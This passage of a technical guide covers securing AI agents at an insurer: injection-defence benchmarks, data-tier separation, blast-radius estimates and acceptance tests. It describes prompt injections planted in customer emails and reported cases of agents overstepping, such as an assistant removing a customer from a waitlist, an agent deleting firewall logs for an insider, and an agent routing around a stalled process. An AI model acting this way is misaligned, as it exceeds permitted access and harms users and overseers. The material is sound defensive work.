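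Kolluri et al. and Kravchenko et al. warn about approval fatigue, the habit of approving frequent requests without reading them. They cite earlier research on security warnings, but neither team measured approval fatigue in people supervising agents. The approval counts for Prudentia come from automated runs in which the researchers assumed that a person would approve every action needed to complete a task. These counts show how many interruptions a design could avoid, but not how carefully people would read the remaining requests.

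The workload alone makes careful reading unlikely. If the customer service agent drafts 3,000 replies a day and one in ten needs approval, reviewing those properly, at two minutes each, would take ten hours. The insurer should approve common types of answer in advance, as with the three reasons for delay, and send only unusual cases to a person. The approval screen should show the exact text, the recipient, and the data's source and label, and the software should supply these details instead of the model. Staff can measure reviewer fatigue by occasionally including a test message that should be rejected and counting how often reviewers approve it.

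### The cost in completed tasks

The 2026 results don't support a single figure for how much information-flow control reduces performance. The table compares each system with the nearest alternative its designers tested.

| System and test | Comparison | Successful attacks or leaks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES and CaMeL, AgentDojo, 2025 | Unprotected agent | Designed to block all | Down by up to 30% |
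| Prudentia, WASP, four OpenAI models | Unprotected agent | 15–61% to 0% | 25–73% to 50–85% |
| APPA, Bench-Corp, three models | Same tasks without enforcement | 30–40% to 0% | 90–93% to 88–90% |
| SPA, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | SPA without flow control | 0.4% to 0% | 53% to 29% |
| FlowSeal, shared document attack, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Identity-and-consent prompt | 52% to 0.5% | 45% to 72% |
| SEAgent, AgentDojo for attacks and two other benchmarks for tasks | Unprotected agent | 39% to 0% | About the same |

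The benchmarks and models differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The results do suggest why the effect on task completion varies so much. Prudentia gained on WASP because its tasks never required the hidden text. APPA lost little because its agent could continue after being blocked. SPA lost almost half of its completed tasks because it rejected a plan outright whenever an important action depended on outside data.

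A perfect score on AgentDojo with a current model reveals little about the defence, because the model may resist the attacks without one. Kravchenko and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 220 AgentDojo episodes with no defence, and it followed none of the planted instructions, whereas the older GPT-4o followed 31%. The score also reveals little about how the system would perform against an attacker who keeps changing the attack, as the contestants in the 2026 hijacking competition did.

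Most of these tests measure whether untrusted text can control an agent, but the insurer's tiers depend equally on whether secret text can reach the wrong reader. The Bench-Corp tests and those by Shim and colleagues come closest to measuring this, but in both cases the designers of the defence also wrote or adapted the tasks. The insurer should measure completion on a sample of its own customer questions before it chooses a design.

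### What the guarantees assume

Several of these systems come with proofs or fixed rules that hold whatever the model writes. Each guarantee depends on conditions outside the model:

| System | What it guarantees | What it assumes besides correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES and Prudentia | No tool call breaks the policy without human approval | The user, planner and tools are trustworthy, and people reject harmful requests |
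| APPA | No message goes to someone outside the list of readers without approval for that exact call | Tools match their descriptions, and the redaction and approval rules are sound |
| SPA | No plan runs if it breaks the flow rules | The user's request is trustworthy, and each tool has the right policy |
| FlowSeal | No protected record reaches an unapproved destination | The second model makes no mistakes |
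| SEAgent | No action completes a path that a rule denies | The rules cover every dangerous path |

Correct labels matter most. If someone labels a medical report "internal", all of these systems will treat it as internal without breaking their formal guarantees. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore counts the labels, and the software that updates them, among the components that an organisation has to trust. It also notes that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy matches what people intended.

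Few organisations will have labelled everything before they start. APPA marks results from unlabelled tools as unknown and lets the agent keep working with them. When the agent tries to use such a result in a sensitive action, the software blocks the action unless a classifier approved by administrators assigns the result a label. The insurer could use this approach while it finishes labelling its internal documents, provided the classifier can't lower a label someone has already set.

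### Separate agents or shrinking permissions

The insurer could replace its three agents with one whose write permissions narrow as it reads more sensitive data. At the start of a session, the agent could write to anyone. After opening a fraud note, it could write only to claims staff, and after opening a medical file, only to staff cleared for that file. It could handle tasks that cross tiers without passing messages to another agent, and it could send a routine email before opening a sensitive file.

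But one sandbox, one memory and one model would then handle data from every tier, so all three would need the controls for restricted data. A fault in the label-tracking software could also expose anything the agent had read. With separate agents, the same fault would do less harm, because the staff agent has no credential for the medical files.

None of these teams compared the two arrangements directly. The closest evidence is that IsolateGPT's separate models reduced task completion far more than SEAgent's flow tracking did. Separation seems to reduce task completion when the parts cannot easily pass results to each other. APPA's branches show that a narrow channel can recover much of the loss, although Kravchenko and colleagues tested them within one agent, not between separate agents.

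The insurer should keep a separate agent for each tier and track labels within each one. For the late claim, the record service can give the customer service agent the payment page and one of the three approved reasons for delay. The investigator's note never enters the agent's context, so the reply can go to the customer.

Questions that cross a tier boundary need their own release service. Suppose the customer asks whether her doctor's report has arrived. The customer service agent can't get the answer from the medical agent, because the limit on chained requests would restrict the medical agent to confidential data. Instead, a small program with no language model can look up the arrival date and return "received" or "not yet received". The head of claims approves that pair of answers once, for release only to the customer concerned. The program takes her number from the login and leaves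 out the clinic's name, which alone could suggest a diagnosis.

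## Estimating and testing how far damage can spread

The insurer now has a separate agent for each of its internal, confidential and restricted tiers, and a small release service for answers that must cross between tiers. Before these agents do real work, the insurer should estimate how much harm one failure could still cause. It also has to test the limits that the estimate depends on, because they may not work as designed.

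### Finding everything an agent can reach

An agent's blast radius includes the data it can open itself and, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), whatever other services will do on its behalf. An agent that can't delete a backup directly may still be able to do it through another service.

Staff can look for indirect routes by drawing a graph. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in AI agents, describes methods that treat permissions as a graph and count every resource a user or program can reach. In the insurer's graph, an arrow would run from an agent to each service it can command, and from each service to the data it can open. Staff start from one agent and follow the arrows until they find nothing new.

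On the graph, arrows lead from the customer service agent to the record service, and from there to all 1,000,000 customer records. The agent can reach only one record if the record service takes the customer's number from the login, but it can reach all of them if that check fails. Staff should write such conditions on the graph, because each one needs a test.

### A worked estimate

Every input below is an assumption that serves only to show the method. One unit is the harm from exposing one internal document.

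| Tier | Records (assumed) | Harm per record (assumed) | Harm if all are exposed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Internal | 400,000 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Confidential | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Restricted | 20,000 | 100 | 2,000,000 |
| Total | 1,420,000 | | 12,400,000 |

Suppose the insurer's original assistant, which can reach everything, has a 5% chance of compromise each year, and that a compromise exposes all the data within reach. The expected yearly loss is

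$$0.05 \times 12{,}400{,}000 = 620{,}000.$$

Now suppose that three agents replace it and that each can reach only one tier. Their assumed yearly chances of compromise are 5% for the staff agent, 2% for the customer service agent and 0.5% for the medical agent. The chances fall because the agents for higher tiers have fewer places to send data. The expected loss becomes

$$(0.05 \times 400{,}000) + (0.02 \times 10{,}000{,}000) + (0.005 \times 2{,}000{,}000) = 230{,}000.$$

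The customer service agent accounts for 200,000 of this. If the insurer can stop this agent, once compromised, after it has exposed 500 records (also an assumption), the most it can expose falls from 10,000,000 units to 5,000. Its expected loss falls to 100, and the total falls to 30,100.

Finally, suppose all three agents depend on one token service, with a 1% yearly chance of a failure that exposes everything. This adds 124,000 to each of the last two totals. The single assistant's 5% already includes such failures.

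| Design | Expected yearly loss | With the shared token service | Most that one compromised agent can expose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One assistant | 620,000 | Already included | 12,400,000 |
| Three agents | 230,000 | 354,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Three agents, with a 500-record limit on customer records | 30,100 | 154,100 | 2,000,000 |

On these assumptions, separating the tiers removes 63% of the expected loss, and the record limit removes 87% of what remains. The limit has such a large effect because the confidential tier contains four-fifths of the total harm, and separating the tiers doesn't stop an agent with access to that tier from reading every customer's record.

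### Changing one assumption

The 2% figure is doubtful because the customer service agent reads email from anyone who writes to the insurer. If all three agents instead have the same 5% chance of compromise as the original assistant, the expected loss is 620,000, the same as with one agent. This is because every record still has a 5% chance of exposure, whichever agent can read it.

Separating the tiers therefore lowers the expected loss only if it makes the individual agents harder to compromise. The record limit lowers the expected loss even if it doesn't. With all three chances of compromise at 5%, the limit reduces the total from 620,000 to 120,250.

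If the insurer limited its original assistant to exposing at most 500 records of any kind, the worst case would be 500 medical files, or 50,000 units, and the expected loss at a 5% chance would be 2,500 units. That is lower than the 30,100 for three agents with a limit on only one of them. The insurer should limit all three, because a 500-record limit on each agent, with the original chances, reduces their total expected loss to 375.

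Separation still helps contain damage if a limit fails. A prompt injection in a customer's email can't expose the medical files through an agent that has no route to them, even if that agent's record counter has stopped working.

### What the expected loss hides

A loss of 620,000 units never actually happens in this model. In 95 years out of 100, the single assistant loses nothing, and in the other five it loses 12.4 million. The three agents would have incidents more often. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is

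$$1 - (0.95 \times 0.98 \times 0.995) \approx 7.4\%,$$

but most of these incidents would involve only internal documents. With the shared token service, four-fifths of the 154,100 comes from a 1% chance of losing everything. An insurer that could survive a loss of 2 million units but not 12.4 million should worry about that 1% more than the average suggests.

The model also assumes that harm adds up evenly across records, but one medical file in the hands of a violent former partner could do more damage than a thousand files that nobody reads. The model leaves out deletions and false entries too, so the insurer would need a second estimate based on its change ratings.

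### Shared components

All the agents rely on shared systems such as the token service, the credential proxy, the data catalogue and the administrators' accounts. An attacker who controls the token service can issue a valid token for any agent, and every enforcement point will accept it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a database incident in which the agent's credential worked on both the live system and the recovery system. The operator thought of the two as separate, but one mistake could destroy both. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of a similar weakness when several agents share a key, because anyone who steals it can act as any of them.

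The token service would add less to the expected yearly loss than the rest of the design (30,100) only if its yearly chance of failure were below about 0.24%, and the insurer cannot demonstrate a figure that small. Giving each tier its own token service would reduce the largest possible loss, but together the services would still add 124,000 if each had a 1% yearly chance of failure.

A better remedy is a limit that doesn't depend on the token service. The claims service could release at most 10,000 customer records a day, whatever tokens its callers present. If staff notice the attack within a day, a failed token service would expose 100,000 units of confidential data instead of 10,000,000, and the token service's expected loss would fall from 124,000 to 25,000. The claims service would need its own counter and administrators, or an attacker who compromised the token service could also raise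 the limit.

### How quickly someone has to act

The 500-record limit holds only if something stops the agent in time. At two records a second, a hijacked agent with access to every customer record would read 500 in just over four minutes and all 1,000,000 in less than six days.

Human organisations respond much more slowly. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which covered 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, confirms the figure that Clinton cites, an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. The average was 81 days in the previous study. Organisations contained only 13% of incidents in less than 30 days. According to ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), IBM found a longer mean of 247 days for breaches in general, though this includes the time needed to identify the breach.

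These figures don't predict how long it would take to stop an agent. Employee negligence caused 53% of the incidents in Ponemon's study, and investigating a person may involve interviews and legal advice that revoking a token doesn't require. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored the study. Even if an organisation took a tenth of the average time, the hijacked agent would have long enough to read every customer record.

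Software therefore has to enforce the limit. The claims service should compare the customers whose records the agent opens with the customers who have open tasks. It can raise an alarm at the first mismatch and block the agent well before 500 mismatches. A simple daily count of opened records won't work, because if the customer service agent drafts 3,000 replies a day, its normal work would take it past 500 records during the morning. The comparison can't detect an attacker who hijacks the agent through many separate conversations and gets one record from each.

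### Acceptance tests

Organisations often overestimate how well they have restricted their agents. SecurityBrief UK reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders in which 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33% enforced least privilege when they set agents up. Of the organisations, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope.

The insurer should run the following tests with the agents' real permissions and software, in a system copy filled with made-up records. No agent should launch until it passes all six.

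| Test | Pass condition | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy unit tests | Every decision and every logged reason matches the expected answer | Any wrong "allow", or a correct refusal for the wrong reason |
| Marked decoy records in each tier | Decoys stay in their tier, and a deliberate read raises an alarm within a minute | A decoy's details in a reply, log, memory or lower-tier index, or no alarm |
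| Harmless instructions in untrusted input | No forbidden action succeeds, even if the model attempts it | A test inbox or server receives anything |
| Attempted cross-tier reads and writes | The receiving system refuses and logs every attempt | Any attempt succeeds, or a refusal reveals that a document exists |
| Tasks the agent can't finish within its limits | The agent stops and tells a person | The agent looks for another credential, tool or agent to finish the job |
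| Revocation drill | Every service refuses the old credentials within four minutes, and running tasks stop | Any service still accepts them, or staff can't find the right control |

**Policy unit tests** send invented requests straight to the policy decision point, without involving a model. With four tiers, there are only 256 combinations of user clearance, agent ceiling, task limit and document tier, so software can check them all in seconds. The minimum rule allows 100 of them and refuses 156. Staff should add requests with missing or misspelt labels, expired tokens, unregistered agents and the wrong compartments.

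The logged reason matters because the policy decision point can refuse a request for a reason other than the one being tested. For example, it should refuse access to a medical file when the catalogue is offline, but that refusal doesn't show that the tier rule works.

The tests should cover changes to data as well as reads. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't authorized to delete them. The matching unit test sends a deletion request under the insider's identity and passes only if the request is refused.

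**Decoy records** describe invented people with distinctive details, such as an unusual surname and an odd payment amount. Staff can search replies, caches and logs for those details. A language model may paraphrase a decoy, so the search should look for several facts, not just one marked phrase.

After launch, decoys can also raise an alarm when an agent opens one, but placing them at random requires many. If an attacker reads 500 of the 20,000 medical files at random, the insurer needs about 120 decoys for a 95% chance that the attacker opens at least one. If the attacker reads 500 of 1,000,000 customer records, it needs about 6,000. It would be more practical to place a few decoys where an attacker is likely to search, such as in records that mention passwords or famous people.

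Staff should place **planted instructions** wherever outsiders can add text, including customers' emails, clinic reports and helpdesk tickets. A typical instruction asks the agent to send a code word to a test inbox. Staff should record separately whether the model followed the instruction and whether the message got out. If the model ignores the instruction, the test doesn't show whether the sandbox would have blocked the message, so staff should repeat it, replacing the model with a simple script that attempts the forbidden action every time.

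Tests with the real model need many repetitions. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that small changes in wording can alter the results of agent evaluations, and it recommends sampling several outputs for the same prompt. If all 300 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, by the approximation used earlier for document checks, and that estimate applies only to attacks like the ones tested. These tests don't measure the yearly chance of compromise, which also depends on how many attackers try and how skilled they are.

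**Cross-tier tests** begin with direct requests, such as the staff agent asking for a medical file. Testers then try the indirect routes on the graph, including memory, caches, backups and other agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, warns that a compromised agent can question another agent over several messages and collect information that no single message reveals.

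The insurer's release service has this weakness because it shows a customer whether a doctor's report has arrived, and someone who checked every day could work out how often a patient sees a specialist. Testers should send it a long series of permitted queries and check that it returns information only about the logged-in customer and stops responding after a set number of queries.

**Unfinishable tasks** can show whether an agent misbehaves when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, describes an assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the system permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't undo. To test for this kind of behaviour, the insurer could ask its customer service agent for a progress report while the claim record is locked.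 The agent should leave the lock alone and say that it can't finish.

**Revocation drills** measure how long a stolen or misused credential keeps working. Staff start a long task, revoke the agent's access, and then try its old token at every service. The target is four minutes because an agent reading at the assumed speed of two records a second would reach the 500-record limit in just over that time. Reusing access decisions for five minutes, as in the earlier example, would miss that target.

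The drill should include partial shutdowns. Clinton recommends planning three levels of shutdown in advance: disabling write operations on one connection, withdrawing access from a group of users, and switching off every connection at once. In Claude Cowork, switching off every connection also takes effect in active sessions. The insurer should run at least one drill outside office hours, with the staff who would be on duty at that time.

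### From observation to enforcement

A new policy will refuse some legitimate requests, and if it does so on the first day for every user, staff will press for exceptions. Many policy systems can run in observation mode, where the policy decision point records what it would refuse but lets the request through. This reveals mistakes without interrupting work, but a leak in observation mode is still a leak. The insurer can introduce the policy in stages:

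1. Run it in observation mode on made-up records from all tiers, and correct the rules and labels.
2. Enforce it for a small group of staff with the internal agent.
3. Add the customer service agent, with an employee sending every reply. Enforce the confidential tier's rules from the first real record.
4. Expand one group at a time, once staff have explained every refusal from the previous week.
5. Go back a stage if a decoy escapes, a cross-tier request succeeds or a revocation drill fails.

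The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing access and autonomy in phases and reducing them after failures. The medical agent should be deployed last and never run in observation mode with real files.

Staff can still learn from refused requests after launch. If many refusals involve unlabelled documents, classification may be incomplete. If agents are repeatedly refused the same procedure document during ordinary tasks, its tier is probably set too high. If an agent opens a customer's email and then immediately requests medical files, staff should suspect an injection, suspend the task and keep the email as evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate advises prioritising the review of cases where a guardrail stops an agent or a human reviewer denies an action.

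A log with no refusals can also be a warning, because it may have stopped recording or the agents may have found a way around the access proxy. A scheduled program can make one forbidden request to each data store every hour and raise an alarm if any refusal is missing from the log.

Refusals can't reveal misuse that the policy allows. For example, an agent might put the fraud investigator's note into a permitted email without triggering a refusal. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of completed tasks.

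### When to test again

Anthropic's incident-response agent, described earlier, began asking another agent for code fixes after a model upgrade, with no other change. Clinton reports that his team reconstructed the episode from the logs afterwards. In its written reasoning, the model noted that it had done what it was asked and that no human had arrived, then considered fixing the problem itself. Requests between the two agents are now a regular part of Anthropic's incident response.

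Every permission test would have given the same result before and after that upgrade, because the permissions hadn't changed. A graph of what the agent could reach would have shown the route through Slack to the agent that wrote code. A test that left the agent waiting while a problem remained unsolved might have shown that the new model would use that route. Clinton advises designing controls for the models an organisation expects to have in six months.

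Different changes call for different tests:

- After a new model version, repeat the planted instructions and the unfinishable tasks.
- After a new tool, agent or connection, redraw the graph and repeat the cross-tier tests.
- After any change to the policy or the labels, run all the policy unit tests.
- After adding a data store, backup or search index, place decoys in it and check the alarm.
- After a change to the token service or the credential proxy, repeat the revocation drill.

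A model provider can change a model without changing its name, so the insurer should request a fixed version and run a short set of tests every week. It should also repeat the full set of tests at least once a year, because small changes to permissions can add up even if none seems important on its own.

### Field evidence on segmentation

No published field study appears to compare organisations that separate their agents by data tier with similar organisations that don't. The closest evidence covers either agents' access in general or network segmentation without agents.

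Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports on telephone interviews with 205 security leaders in December 2025. Among organisations that gave AI systems more access than necessary, 76% had an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that applied least privilege. Both rates seem to include suspected incidents. Across the whole sample, 35% had confirmed an incident and another 24% only suspected one.

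The survey doesn't show that excess access caused the incidents. Organisations that use AI for more work may both give it more access and have more opportunities for incidents. A manager who has just handled an incident may also be quicker to call the access excessive. Teleport sells access-control software, so it has a commercial interest in the result, although the survey also includes a finding that is unflattering to customers. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployment reported incidents more than twice as often as the others (72% against 33%).

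Akamai's *Segmentation Impact Study* (2025) surveyed 1,200 organisations and found that, on ordinary networks, those with microsegmentation contained ransomware 21.4% faster on average, and 32.6% faster among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Akamai sells microsegmentation, and organisations that adopt it tend to be larger and better staffed, which could explain some of the difference. Even if microsegmentation caused the whole difference and worked equally well for agents, cutting 67 days by 21.4% would leave almost 53 days.

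*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) modelled two real networks, at a university and a care organisation, before and after microsegmentation. Measures of exposure and resistance to attack improved by 60–90%. The researchers counted the routes an attacker could take, much as the insurer's graph does, and didn't observe any attacks. Their "before" network let every machine contact every other, so the improvement looks larger than it would for a company that already had some internal barriers. One of the four researchers worked for ditno, a microsegmentation supplier.

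*How segmented is my network?* (2026) points out that real networks are usually segmented unevenly and bit by bit. A survey that sorts organisations into "segmented" and "unsegmented" may therefore put very different designs in the same group.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviewed 18 studies of how security controls affected real organisations. It includes no result for segmentation, but warns against treating missing evidence as evidence of failure, because researchers can scan a company's internet-facing servers far more easily than they can examine its internal controls. The review found that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. Multi-factor authentication, for example, cut the compromise of individual accounts by 99% in one study, but had the weakest effect of eleven controls in another study of whole organisations. Segmentation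 could likewise have little effect at an insurer that buys a segmentation product but leaves one old database password in a script.
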